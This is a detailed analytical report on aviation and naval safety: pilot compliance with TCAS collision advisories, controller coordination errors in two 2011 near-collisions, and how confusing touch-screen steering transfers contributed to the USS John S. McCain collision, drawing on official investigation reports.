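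Even the lenient figures are not reassuring, particularly for cases like Überlingen, where both aircraft were level and needed to climb or descend. In the study's 38 cases of level aircraft with climb or descend advisories, 2 had fully complied after eight seconds, 11 had responded too weakly, 24 had not responded and 1 had gone the wrong way. The sample is small, and the radar data could be off by several seconds. Some crews may just have been slow, but Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews frequently failed to follow these advisories correctly, regardless of how long the advisories lasted.

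The outcomes seem to match the arithmetic. Among close encounters, the four crews that followed a descend advisory by the strict method passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The two that went the opposite way passed 50 and 69 feet from it. These cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they do not show how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS.

Other sources report somewhat better compliance. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 percent for follow-up alarms. *TCAS RA not followed* summarizes a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15 percent of advisories. The main reason, in 45 percent of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft can't fully explain the poor compliance,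 since the radar study also found it at high altitudes, where aircraft close quickly and are harder to see.

The best measure of whether the new rule has fixed the problem at Überlingen would be how many crews disobeyed TCAS because a controller had told them something else, but none of these figures shows that. In 84 percent of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft got an advisory, so most of the poor responses did not involve two crews with coordinated manoeuvres.

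### Reversing the advisory when a crew disobeys

Engineers can also design TCAS to cope with a crew that disobeys an advisory. The version in use in 2002 could reverse an advisory, but it did not do so at Überlingen. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with a modification to the reversal logic that existed before the accident, TCAS reversed the first advisories. The BFU concluded that the aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal.

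This solution would have suited Überlingen well. The Boeing's crew was already following its advisories, and a reversal would have told the Tupolev's crew to do what it was already doing. However, the simulation assumed that the Boeing's crew would respond promptly, even though it had just pushed the aircraft into a steep descent and would now have to pull it into a climb. According to EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study*, TCAS version 7.1, which is now mandatory in Europe, has improved reversal logic.

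Actual reversals are too rare to show how well they work. Michalski and Drozdowski recorded five that came as a second advisory. By the strict method of classifying responses, two crews followed the reversal, one responded too strongly, one too weakly and one in the opposite direction.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Pilots normally respond to a resolution advisory by disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand. On some newer aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. Airbus presents this function as a way to improve compliance, citing EUROCONTROL's finding that more than 40 percent of advisories are not followed correctly.

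Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested several ways to improve compliance at Georgia Tech. On average, pilots complied for 96.6 percent of the duration of an advisory, but they complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A training programme was effective, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but made compliance much worse for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. This trade-off is hard to accept because a crossing manoeuvre leaves less room for hesitation.

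An autopilot that flies advisories would probably help most with slow and weak responses. It would do less for a crew that has decided to obey the controller, because they can still disconnect it. At Überlingen, the copilot had to persuade his colleagues to climb, whereas with this function the aircraft would have climbed unless someone decided to stop it. The drawback is one more mode that the autopilot enters by itself, and pilots who are used to disconnecting the autopilot have to learn when to leave it connected.

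### Showing advisories to controllers

The BFU also recommended sending resolution advisories automatically to controllers, a measure called downlink. The pilots' federation IFALPA had already asked for this in *ACAS Improvements* (2003), arguing that controllers need to know when an aircraft has an advisory. Pilots' radio reports are a poor substitute, as the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after it was issued and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs.

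At Überlingen, downlink might have prevented the controller's second order, which he gave seven seconds after the resolution advisories, just as the commander had pulled back on the column. It would have been too late to prevent the first order, which he gave seven seconds before the advisories. The radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so the chance of an update arriving between the advisories and the second order would have been a little better than half. The controller would then have had to notice the advisory, see that it contradicted him, and either say nothing or tell the crew to follow it. Faster updates would improve the odds, and the BFU also recommended refreshing the picture at least every eight seconds.

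Controllers generally liked the idea when they tried it. In an experiment in November 2003, described in EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009), 30 controllers from ten European centres saw advisories on their screens, and most of them saw clear operational benefits. Their approval is encouraging, but it does not show that they would make fewer mistakes. The wider EUROCONTROL project, *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project*, found downlink technically feasible and potentially good for safety, but did not have enough data to quantify the benefit. (ACAS is the international term for systems such as TCAS.)

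One objection to showing controllers the advisories is that it is unclear what they should do with them. If a controller sees an advisory that the pilot hasn't reported, it is also unclear who is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Some controllers fear that a court could use the display against them after a collision, although a court could also ask why they did not have it.

The compliance data point to a further problem beyond those fears. Downlink shows what TCAS advised, but many crews do something else, at least for the first several seconds. A controller who sees "climb" beside an aircraft may assume that it is climbing. With downlink, the Zurich controller would have seen that advice beside an aircraft that was descending. The display is therefore safest as a signal to stop giving instructions, because using it to predict where the aircraft will go is risky.

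SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports simulation trials at Langen, in Germany. The trials confirmed that showing controllers the advisories was feasible, but did not establish the best procedure or whether it made flying safer. The simulator could not reproduce authentic advisories, so the researchers collected no quantitative results. Brooker, in *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems*, recommends keeping any display as simple as possible and using reports of real near misses to assess its benefits and disadvantages.

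*RA Downlink* reports that by April 2015 several air traffic services had decided to show advisories to controllers, while Britain's regulator had asked its service not to. ICAO had no provisions on downlink, and the services that used it differed in how much they displayed and what they expected controllers to do. Michalski and Drozdowski built their study from advisory messages that aircraft had sent to the ground, so the technical obstacle has largely gone in Europe. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how often controllers contradict an advisory in centres that display it and in centres that do not.

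## Two near-collisions between air traffic controllers' areas in 2011

The controller at Überlingen was working alone, but several controllers were involved in each of two near-collisions in 2011. On 10 June, five controllers in Geneva and Zurich shared responsibility for an Airbus A319 over Switzerland, and none of them noticed that its crew had permission to descend 3,000 feet lower than the controllers' computer system showed. Five months earlier, off New York, two controllers and a colleague helping them sent a Boeing 777 and two military transports to the same altitude.

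### Over Switzerland, 10 June 2011

The Airbus, a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Stuttgart, was descending towards the boundary between the Geneva and Zurich control centres. A business jet that had taken off from Zurich was climbing towards it. The two centres had agreed that Geneva would hand over Stuttgart-bound flights to Zurich at FL280, so they did not have to telephone each other about each one.

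According to the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165*, the Geneva radar controller told the Airbus crew to descend to FL250 but at the same time entered FL280 in the computer system. Nine seconds later, the aircraft's transponder was transmitting the level the crew had selected, FL250. The controller did not notice the discrepancy and could not explain it afterwards.

A different Geneva team was handling the jet and, after checking with the first team, cleared it to climb to FL270. According to the computer, the Airbus would stop 1,000 feet above the jet, which is the minimum separation. In fact, the Airbus crew intended to descend through the jet's level.

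| People | What could have revealed the error | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva radar controller | His own words and his entry | He did not notice that they differed |
| Geneva planner, who was a trainee, and the trainee's coach | The instruction on the radio | They were discussing other traffic |
| Zurich radar controller and planner | The crew's first call, "descending level two five zero" | They expected FL280 |
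| Two Geneva controllers handling the jet | Nothing, until an alert sounded | Their screen did not show the Airbus |
| Airbus crew | Their clearance to FL250 | Nothing told them that Zurich expected FL280 |
| Jet crew | The Airbus on their TCAS display | They could not tell where it would level off |

The Zurich radar controller had a particular reason to miss the number, because she also expected the crew to report their heading and asked for it when they left it out. She could not tell from the radar where the aircraft would level off, because an aircraft descending through FL300 looks the same whether it will stop at FL280 or FL250.

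The Geneva planner eventually noticed that the Airbus was approaching FL280 without slowing its descent, and telephoned Zurich. At almost the same moment, the Zurich radar controller saw the Airbus at FL272 and told the crew to stop at FL270. This was the nearest level she could use, but the jet was climbing to it. The aircraft were about 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 13.5 nautical miles a minute, so they would reach each other in about 45 seconds.

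The two planners agreed on the telephone that both aircraft should turn left. Zurich told the Airbus to do so, but the plan did not reach the jet's radar controller in time. He told the jet to descend immediately and then to turn right, which tended to bring the aircraft closer together. TCAS had already advised the jet to climb. Its crew started to comply, then obeyed the controller instead, as the Tupolev's crew had done at Überlingen. Both of the jet's pilots were managers who shared responsibility for their airline's operations manual, which discussed the Überlingen collision and included an instruction to follow TCAS.

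The radar showed the aircraft 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically at their closest point. Two other recordings gave vertical distances of 130 and 236 feet.

### Clicking while speaking

Controllers who used paper strips followed the rule "write as you speak", so that the strip always showed the latest clearance. When the Swiss centres replaced the strips with labels on the radar screen, the rule became "click as you speak". The controller gives the level by radio and enters it in the aircraft's label with a mouse. He no longer has to look back and forth between radar and strip, and his planner sees the entry immediately. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board accepted that the change made controllers considerably more efficient.

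A controller who speaks and clicks at the same time doesn't use one action to check the other. Airline crews instead enter the new level in the aircraft's system first and then read back the number on the display, so the controller has a chance to hear a wrong entry. The investigators considered the controllers' method a contributing factor.

They also suggested, plausibly, that the controller may have said FL250 out of habit while entering the correct level, FL280. FL250 was the lowest level in his airspace, and many descending flights left at that level. FL280 was an exception for Stuttgart.

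The entry was what the agreement with Zurich required, so even colleagues who checked it had good reason to trust it. They might have questioned a less plausible number. The computer also used the entry, and found no conflict between an Airbus stopping at FL280 and a jet stopping at FL270. The separate short-term conflict alert, which uses the aircraft's actual movements, sounded only about 35 seconds before the dangerous convergence in Zurich and 28 seconds before it in Geneva.

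The ordinary readback is a poor defence against this kind of error. It checks whether the pilot heard what the controller said, and this crew had heard correctly. If the Zurich radar controller had stated the level, FL280, when the crew first called, the crew could have exposed the mistake by replying that they had been cleared to FL250. But controllers had got into the habit of leaving out parts of a clearance to keep the frequency free.

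### Five people and one display

The earlier calculation for two people can be extended to five. Suppose each person independently keeps track of an aircraft's cleared level and is right 95 percent of the time. All five are right about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). In the other 23 percent of cases at least one person is wrong, but all five are wrong only about once in three million cases, so someone can almost always catch an error. The team loses this protection when everyone relies on the same entry.

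If all five rely only on a display that is right 95 percent of the time, they always agree, and in the other 5 percent of cases they are all wrong and nobody can catch the error. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which four people read the display and the fifth relies only on the radio.

| Arrangement | Everyone right | People disagree | Everyone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent people | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
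| Five people reading one display | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Four reading the display, one listening independently | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

The shared display has an advantage, since the independent team has to resolve a disagreement in almost a quarter of cases. But with a single independent listener, undetected errors are 20 times rarer. If that person listens only half the time and otherwise reads the display, undetected errors rise from 0.25 percent to about 2.6 percent. The Geneva planner and coach could have been independent listeners, but they were busy at the critical moment.

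The calculation assumes that everyone is equally reliable, that people read the display correctly, that anyone who disagrees speaks up, and that the team then works out who is right. Real teams don't fully meet these assumptions. People who hear an unexpected number may assume they misheard it. People's mistakes are also related even when they don't share a display, because they share expectations. Both Zurich controllers heard the crew give the correct level, but both expected FL280.

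The 95 percent figure is only an illustration. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites earlier research in which between one in a hundred and one in sixteen air traffic communications contained an error, so 95 percent is near the pessimistic end for speech. Entries on a screen may be more or less reliable.

Controllers catch many errors by listening and watching. *Mode S* (Edmunds, 2010) describes a ten-day trial in 2006 at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. Controllers prevented 1,454 actual or potential "level busts", in which an aircraft departs from its cleared level. By comparison, NATS had about 400 level busts in the whole of 2009. In many of the 1,454 cases, however, the crew had only failed to state their cleared level when they first called.

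### Off New York, 20 January 2011

In the New York incident, an American Airlines 777 bound for São Paulo was climbing to FL230 while two Air Force C-17s, returning from aerial refuelling, were descending from FL250 to 10,000 feet. The controllers had to work out a new plan within about a minute. The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Group Factual Report* (2012) reconstructs the incident from recordings and interviews.

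One controller was handling the 777 and another the C-17s. The C-17s' controller had already accepted the 777 in the computer, so he expected to be able to talk to its crew. He called them twice without an answer because the 777's controller, who was still separating it from another airliner, had not yet told them to change frequency. The computer therefore showed the 777 as handed over while only its original controller could give it instructions.

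A third controller had come over from a neighbouring position to help the C-17s' controller, and relayed his request by telephone.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:34:01 | The C-17s' controller tells them to stop at FL210 |
| 22:34:06 | He asks the helper to have the 777 stopped at FL200. The 777's controller is listening to another crew read out a long flight plan and says he will call back |
| 22:34:52 | The 777's controller calls back, and the helper says "stop him at 20, stop him at 21" |
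| A few seconds later | With the line still open, the helper tells the C-17s' controller to stop them at FL220. The 777's controller overhears this and thinks it is meant for the 777 |
| 22:34:58 | The C-17s' controller tells them to maintain FL220 |
| 22:35:01 | The 777's controller tells its crew to maintain FL220 |
| 22:35:30 | The 777's crew reports that TCAS has told them to descend |

The original plan put the 777 at FL200 and the C-17s at FL210, and the revised plan put them at FL210 and FL220 respectively. Either plan would have kept the C-17s 1,000 feet above the 777, but the 777's controller never got a clear account of either. He told investigators that he was "just guessing" what his colleague was doing with the C-17s.

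The 777's controller told the helper that he would turn the plane 30 degrees to the right, but he did not repeat the altitude. The helper remembered hearing about the turn but did not fully take it in, because he was thinking about vertical separation. If the controller had said "stopping American at 220", the helper could have corrected him immediately.

The 777's controller did not mention FL220 to the helper until about 20 seconds after giving it to the crew. He asked where the C-17s were going, and the helper said they were turning left, although their controller had ordered a right turn. The helper added that he had wanted the 777 stopped at 21. The 777's controller replied that it had stopped at 22. Seconds later, the 777's crew reported the TCAS advisory.

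Shortly before the aircraft passed, the C-17s' controller told the C-17 crew that the 777 below them should be levelling at FL210, but he later explained that he too had been unsure what the 777 was doing. The aircraft passed about 0.38 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. Because the C-17s were flying in formation, their crews had set TCAS to a mode that warns of traffic but does not advise a climb or descent, so only the 777 had an advisory to follow.

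The controllers' memories were less reliable than the recordings. The 777's controller first recalled that the helper had asked for FL210, then said he had not heard the helper coordinate that altitude. He also said the helper had not conveyed urgency and should have said "break for control", which demands an immediate response. This criticism was reasonable, but the 777's controller had told the helper he would call back, and he could have repeated the altitude himself.

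The centre had another safeguard, a conflict-prediction tool of the kind the FAA had tested around 2000, but the controller said it was so inaccurate in these sectors that controllers ignored its alerts. This is one person's account, though it fits the FAA's finding that controllers trusted such a tool least when they were busy.

The New York computer record was also wrong. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB's final report found that the radar labels still showed the old clearances, FL230 for the 777 and 10,000 feet for the C-17s. There is some doubt about the 777's label, because a question in an earlier interview implies that it showed FL220. The 777's controller told its crew that the C-17s were leaving FL220 for 10,000 feet, which suggests that he was relying on their outdated clearance.

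Still, accurate labels would have solved less in New York than in Switzerland. The Swiss controllers had a workable plan, which would have kept the aircraft apart if the Airbus crew had received the clearance in the computer. In New York, correct labels would have shown that both sides were heading for FL220, but not which of them was supposed to be there. To settle that, the two controllers needed to agree on the plan. In its final report, the NTSB blamed incomplete and incorrect coordination, with departures from standard phraseology as a contributing factor.

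### Comparing the cleared level with the selected level

The Airbus's transponder was sending the level its crew had selected, which could have exposed the Swiss error. Radar stations recorded this level, but the Geneva and Zurich controllers could not see it. The Swiss investigators found that a computer alarm comparing it with the level the controller had entered would have sounded more than three minutes before the incident and would very probably have given the controllers time to resolve the conflict.

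An older kind of alarm compares the entered level with the aircraft's actual altitude. According to SKYbrary's *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)* (2025), it normally sounds only after an aircraft has gone past its level, typically by at least 200 feet. Over Switzerland, it would have sounded at about FL278. The Zurich controller noticed the problem at FL272, so at the Airbus's rate of descent the alarm would have alerted her less than 20 seconds sooner.

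A second Swiss incident in August 2011 strengthened the case for comparing the level a crew selects with the level it was cleared to. An easyJet crew correctly read back a clearance to FL350 but set FL390 and climbed towards an Alitalia aircraft at FL370. SKYbrary's *A319 / A321, en-route, west north west of Geneva, Switzerland 2011* reports that this comparison would have warned Geneva controllers more than six minutes before their conflict alert did.

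Geneva and Zurich introduced the check in two stages. From June 2012, controllers could open a window that showed an aircraft's selected level, but they had to make the comparison themselves. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2244* describes an incident in May 2013, when controllers were working this way. A Geneva controller cleared another easyJet flight to FL360 and then, eight seconds later, mistakenly to FL380. The crew read back the second level correctly. The controller noticed the selected level 57 seconds later, three seconds before the conflict alert sounded. The easyJet aircraft lost separation from an aircraft at FL370. That aircraft's crew climbed to avoid it and came too close to a third aircraft at FL380.

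The automatic alarm entered service at both centres in December 2013, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Safety recommendation no. 462* (2013). It would have caught the June 2011 error because the controller said one level and entered another. If he had also entered FL250, the levels would have matched and the alarm would not have sounded. But his colleagues would have seen FL250 on their screens and could have noticed that it conflicted with the jet's climb.

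The best figures on the effect of showing selected levels come from London, where NATS began doing so in December 2005. Edmunds reports that risk exposure from three kinds of error, adjusted for the severity of the resulting level busts, was 63 percent lower in 2006 than in 2005. The errors, all made by pilots, were a correct readback followed by the wrong action, an incorrect readback, and a readback by the wrong aircraft. The figure therefore does not measure how well the display reveals when a controller says the wrong level.

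It is also a before-and-after comparison by the organisation that introduced the display, during a campaign to make pilots and controllers more aware of level busts. Edmunds acknowledges that other factors influenced the result. The display probably still helped, because the reports include cases in which it exposed a mistake. One controller cleared the wrong aircraft to climb because its callsign was similar, saw its selected level change, and corrected the error before the aircraft lost separation.

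Such a check has limits even when controllers pay attention to it. Edmunds found 35 cases in which the autopilot failed to level off at the selected altitude. Crews may also legitimately select an intermediate level on the way to their cleared one, which can set off an alarm. IFALPA's *Downlink of pilot selected levels* (2019) says that the resulting queries have caused confusion and arguments on the radio, but still calls for controllers to keep the alarms. ICAO's *Analysis of False SFL Mismatch Alarm in ATM Automation System* also describes false alarms caused by bad data at Chengdu, in China.

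The alarm would have been less useful in New York. If the labels still showed FL230 and 10,000 feet after both crews had selected FL220, the alarm would have sounded for both aircraft. But each controller had just assigned FL220 himself and might have taken it as a reminder to update the label. Software that compared the two aircraft's selected levels with each other would have identified the conflict more directly.

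Much less is known about what changed in New York. *FAA Investigates Near Collision 777 and C-17s*, a news story reposted on a pilots' forum, quotes an FAA spokeswoman as saying that the centre's staff were reviewing various procedures. Her statement is weak evidence of a lasting change and no evidence of its effect.

Researchers are developing software to check what people say. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to compare a pilot's readback with the controller's instruction, and can catch a pilot who repeats a heading of 330 as 30. It probably would not have caught the error over Switzerland, because the instruction itself was wrong and the crew understood it correctly. To catch that error, software would have to compare what the controller said with what he entered. In New York, it would also have had to follow what the controllers said to each other by telephone and across the desk.

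## The USS John S. McCain collision: steering control spread over several consoles

On 21 August 2017, steering control on the American destroyer John S. McCain moved to the console next to the helmsman's. Nobody on the bridge knew, and the helmsman reported that the steering had failed. About three minutes later, the destroyer crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors.

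The two main accounts are the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (October 2017) and the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The Navy kept its more detailed investigations confidential. Miller, Rose and colleagues investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, reviewing a confidential Navy report and interviewing the helmsman.

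### Stations, modes and throttles

In 2016 the Navy replaced the destroyer's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which uses touch screens and needs fewer sailors. Its two main stations, the helm and the lee helm, are side by side on one console. The helm can control both steering and speed, but the lee helm takes over speed when the captain wants to divide the work.

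Sailors could steer from five places, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the report of Singapore's accident investigators. These were the helm, the lee helm, two other stations on the bridge, and aft steering, a backup station at the rear of the ship. How control passed between them depended on the steering mode:

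- In computer-assisted manual mode, steering orders go through a computer. A transfer requires one sailor to act at each of the two stations.
- In backup manual mode, steering orders go from a wheel through analog circuits. Any other station can take control without permission.

The backup mode has this feature so that sailors elsewhere can take over at once if an attack destroys the bridge. The helm and aft steering also each have a large red override button that transfers steering to that station when pressed.

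The ship has two propellers, each with its own throttle on the screen. When the throttles are "ganged", or linked, moving one moves both. When they are separate, the crew can run the propellers at different speeds to help turn the ship. Transferring the throttles to another station unlinked them, and the sailor there had to link them again.

There are 12 possible arrangements of steering and throttle control, even counting only the helm and lee helm and ignoring the modes. Steering can be at either station. Both throttles can be at the same station, linked or separate, or each station can have one throttle. The captain would order one of the 12 arrangements, and the crew had to take several steps to reach it.

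### Why the captain chose the backup mode

The captain had good reason to distrust the new system. Miller and colleagues report that it issued 63 alerts in August 2017. Most were about the steering, and the crew quickly resolved most of them. The ship was heading to Singapore, where technicians were going to check the system. At about 04:35, after another false alarm, the captain ordered backup manual mode.

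The captain told the NTSB that the backup mode gave a more direct connection to the steering, and that other captains also preferred it. Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the investigations, notes that the written guidance made computer-assisted manual the normal mode, but crews on similar ships commonly used the backup. Using a less automated mode seems sensible when the automation is unreliable, but this one also removed the need for a second sailor to confirm a transfer of steering control. Miller and colleagues say that the danger was not clear to the captain or even to the Navy.

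### From the order to the collision

At about 05:19, the destroyer was making 20 knots in heavy traffic and overtaking the tanker, which was ahead and to the left. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the speed. The helmsman had just taken over so that a colleague could eat, and had steered the ship alone only six times before. The captain ordered the lee helm to take the throttles. He had not told the crew he might do this when they planned the passage.

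The boatswain's mate of the watch, who supervised both sailors, began to transfer the throttles one at a time. The times below come from the Navy's timeline, and the crew's beliefs come from what they told investigators.

| Time | Who had steering | Who had the throttles | What people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 05:20:39 | Helm, backup manual | Helm, linked | The crew had the right picture |
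| 05:20:39 | Lee helm, computer-assisted | Helm | The helmsman thought he still had steering, then that it had failed. The lee helmsman did not know he had it |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm has the left, helm the right | The bridge team was dealing with a steering failure |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm, separate | The lee helmsman remembered linking them |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering, backup manual | Lee helm, separate | Some sailors on the bridge thought their red button would send steering aft |
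| 05:23:16 | Helm, backup manual | Lee helm, separate | The officers wanted aft steering to have control |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm, matched three seconds earlier | Aft steering had control, as the officers intended |
| 05:23:58 | Collision | | |

Nobody has established who moved the steering to the lee helm. The boatswain's mate and the lee helmsman both said they had been transferring thrust, and they and the helmsman denied touching anything that could have moved the steering. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm station had probably taken control of the steering by mistake. The timing fits that conclusion, since control of the left throttle moved there eight seconds after the steering did. Someone may have selected the wrong item and then the right one, without realizing that the first selection had also taken effect.

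The helmsman turned the wheel slightly each way and the ship did not respond. He could not tell from the wheel whether the steering was broken or someone else controlled it, much as a pilot at Bangalore or San Francisco could not tell the autothrottle's mode from his own switch. Both sailors' screens named the station in control, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print.

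The transfer also moved the rudders to the centre. The helmsman had been holding them one to four degrees to the right against the current, so the ship began to drift left, towards the tanker. The bridge team responded as if the machinery had failed. The conning officer, who gives the steering orders, had the crew switch to the standby steering units. They did so within about 15 seconds, but this could not help because the original units were working. The lee helmsman, in the next seat, had the steering for 2 minutes and 22 seconds, but nobody checked whether he had it.

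### The mode changed with the station

The emergency procedure for a loss of steering began with pressing the red override button. Soule reports that the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety, skipped this step because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode. It had been in that mode for about 44 minutes, but the mode changed when the lee helm took the steering in computer-assisted mode. She had mode confusion because this transfer had gone unnoticed.

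The helmsman also left the button alone, but because he thought it would send control to aft steering. Two different false beliefs kept both people from pressing it, so neither had cause to challenge the other. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button at the helm when the problem began would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

### One propeller slows down

At 05:22:05 the captain ordered the speed reduced to 10 knots. The lee helmsman now controlled both throttles, but they were separate, and he slowed only the left propeller. Its commanded speed fell from 87 revolutions per minute to 44, while the right propeller's stayed at 87. The right propeller now pushed harder than the left, which turned the ship further left.

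Before the order, the ship was turning at about 0.25 degrees a second. At that rate, it would have turned about 19 degrees in the 77 seconds before the lee helmsman matched the throttles, but it turned about 33. The comparison is rough because the turn might have sped up somewhat anyway, but the NTSB also found that the mismatched throttles accelerated it.

The executive officer, the second in command, noticed that the ship was not slowing as expected and told the captain, who ordered 5 knots to make the ship safer. The commanded speed of the left propeller then fell to 32 revolutions per minute, but that of the right propeller still did not change, so the imbalance between them increased.

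The bridge crew had the information to find this mistake. When NTSB investigators visited a similar destroyer, they could read the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship swung left. That reading suggested something other than the rudders was turning the ship, but he and the executive officer concentrated on the steering because it had given so many alarms before.

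### Three more transfers

Sailors reached aft steering and took control at 05:23:01, but steering returned to the helm fifteen seconds later. Miller and colleagues report that a sailor had pressed the red button on the bridge, thinking it would send control aft. Professional Mariner reports that nobody pressed the bridge button. The Navy's timeline shows only that the helm took control in backup manual mode, which it could have done without the button. Miller and colleagues' explanation is plausible because many of the crew misunderstood the button.

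For the next 11 seconds, the helm controlled the steering and the lee helm controlled both throttles, as the captain had ordered about four minutes earlier. The throttles matched for the last three of those seconds. Then aft steering took control again, on the officers' orders.

When aft steering took control, its console was set to 33 degrees of left rudder, which briefly turned the rudders towards the tanker. The U.S. Navy blames the aft helmsman for not checking the rudder position before taking control. Singapore's investigators say the setting was left over from a steering test. Both explanations may be right, since a check would have revealed the leftover setting. The crew then applied 15 degrees of right rudder, which had almost stopped the turn by 14 seconds before the collision.

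By then, the bridge team had little attention left for the tanker. A lookout on the bridge told the combat information centre, a separate room that gathers data on nearby ships, that the destroyer was closing on the tanker. The centre relayed the report back to the bridge, yet some people there did not know a collision was imminent until it happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*.

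### What the tanker's captain assumed

The master of the Alnic MC saw a warship overtake him and turn across his path. He assumed it was crossing deliberately and was fast enough to pass ahead. The destroyer was not broadcasting its identity and movements on the automatic system that merchant ships use. Its crew did not announce the steering problem by radio, but they switched on two red lights, which mean that a ship cannot manoeuvre normally. The master saw the lights but could not remember when.

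The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau thought that the Alnic MC's master should have sounded a warning and slowed down more. It put another master through the same situation in a simulator. He also slowed instead of turning, but ordered the engines full astern, whereas the Alnic MC's master had only reduced to half ahead moments before impact. The NTSB was more lenient, finding that the Alnic MC's master could not reasonably have recognized the danger in time. That seems fair, since the destroyer's officers did not know why it was turning.

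### How the investigators weighed the causes

The NTSB and the Navy agree on most of the events but not on how much each cause mattered. The table compares the NTSB's conclusions with those in the Navy's published collision report.

| Cause | NTSB | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Interface design | Made the crew's errors more likely | Not among the stated causes |
| Backup manual mode | Contributed to the accident | Allowed the transfer, but not among the stated causes |
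| Training | Insufficient, and part of the probable cause | Insufficient knowledge of the controls, one of three stated causes |
| Procedures | Inadequate, and part of the probable cause | The crew broke the rules for avoiding collisions |
| Fatigue | Impaired the crew's awareness and response | No finding for this ship |
| Supervision | The Navy failed to oversee the ship effectively | The captain used poor judgment, and senior officers did not question his order or the reported failure |

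In its formal statement of probable cause, the NTSB names the Navy's lack of oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The touch screens appear in the 27 detailed findings, which PassageMaker reprints, but not in that statement, so headlines that blame the collision on them go somewhat further than the investigators did.

The case against the design is still strong. Paradies (2019) reports the NTSB's finding that the propulsion controls and the menus for transferring steering did not meet the Defense Department's human-factors standards. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* describes a replica of the console that its journalists built. They say it shows how easily a sailor could miss which station had the steering or whether the throttles were linked. Other destroyers had used versions of the system for years without a major accident,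 so the journalists go too far when they wonder whether any amount of training would have been adequate.

The procedures had basic gaps, and Soule lists several that the NTSB found. The operating instructions did not explain how to move engine control between bridge stations or how to link the throttles, and did not warn that some actions unlinked them automatically. The ship's procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another. A sailor could have read all these documents carefully and still not known how to carry out the captain's order.

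Training did not make up for this. Sailors on this ship could qualify without showing that they could transfer control. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from a cruiser that did not have the system, and the chief petty officer responsible for training had himself received at most an hour of instruction.

The crew was also tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, according to Professional Mariner, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before. Strangely, the Navy made no finding about fatigue, even though its report on another destroyer's collision two months earlier, in the same document, has a section on it.

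Fatigue also complicates the Navy's strongest criticism of the captain. He had rejected advice to bring in a larger and more specialized team before entering the strait. The Navy thinks a collision would have been unlikely if he had accepted it, and a more experienced helmsman might well have made the hurried transfer unnecessary. But Miller and colleagues report that the captain wanted to give his sailors another hour of sleep. He was choosing between the risks of a tired crew and a less experienced one, although the crowded strait was a poor place to rely on less experienced sailors.

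On the whole, the NTSB's emphasis on the organisation is more convincing. Carelessness might explain why one sailor misunderstood the red button, but it doesn't explain well why many did, or why captains on several ships preferred the mode with fewer safeguards. The Navy's position was also less uniform than its collision report suggests, since a wider review it released at about the same time acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust. Even so, the captain and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and in 2019 a Navy spokesman still cited complacency and overconfidence among the causes.

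### What the Navy changed

The Navy's quickest changes were new instructions. It warned the crews of all its destroyers that the system could let them transfer control by accident, or leave them unaware of which station had control. It also required captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system. The McCain's captain had ordered the same division of work, but a crew that always works this way can set it up in open water instead of improvising it beside other ships. From late 2018, captains also had to certify that their crews could transfer control.

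Naval Technology reports that the NTSB recommended crews use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. This most directly addresses how the accident began, because in those modes the lee helm could not have taken the steering without some action at the helm. A new helmsman expecting a transfer of thrust could still confirm a transfer of steering by accident. Captains would also have to rely on automation that had given the McCain's captain repeated false alarms, so the Navy would have to make the system more reliable too.

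The best-known change is the return to physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to install them on every destroyer of this class that had touch-screen throttles, starting in summer 2020. The seven-year plan covered 32 existing ships as well as new ones, and it included simpler touch screens. With two levers side by side, a sailor can see or feel when one is further forward than the other. A colleague standing behind can see it too, without reading a menu.

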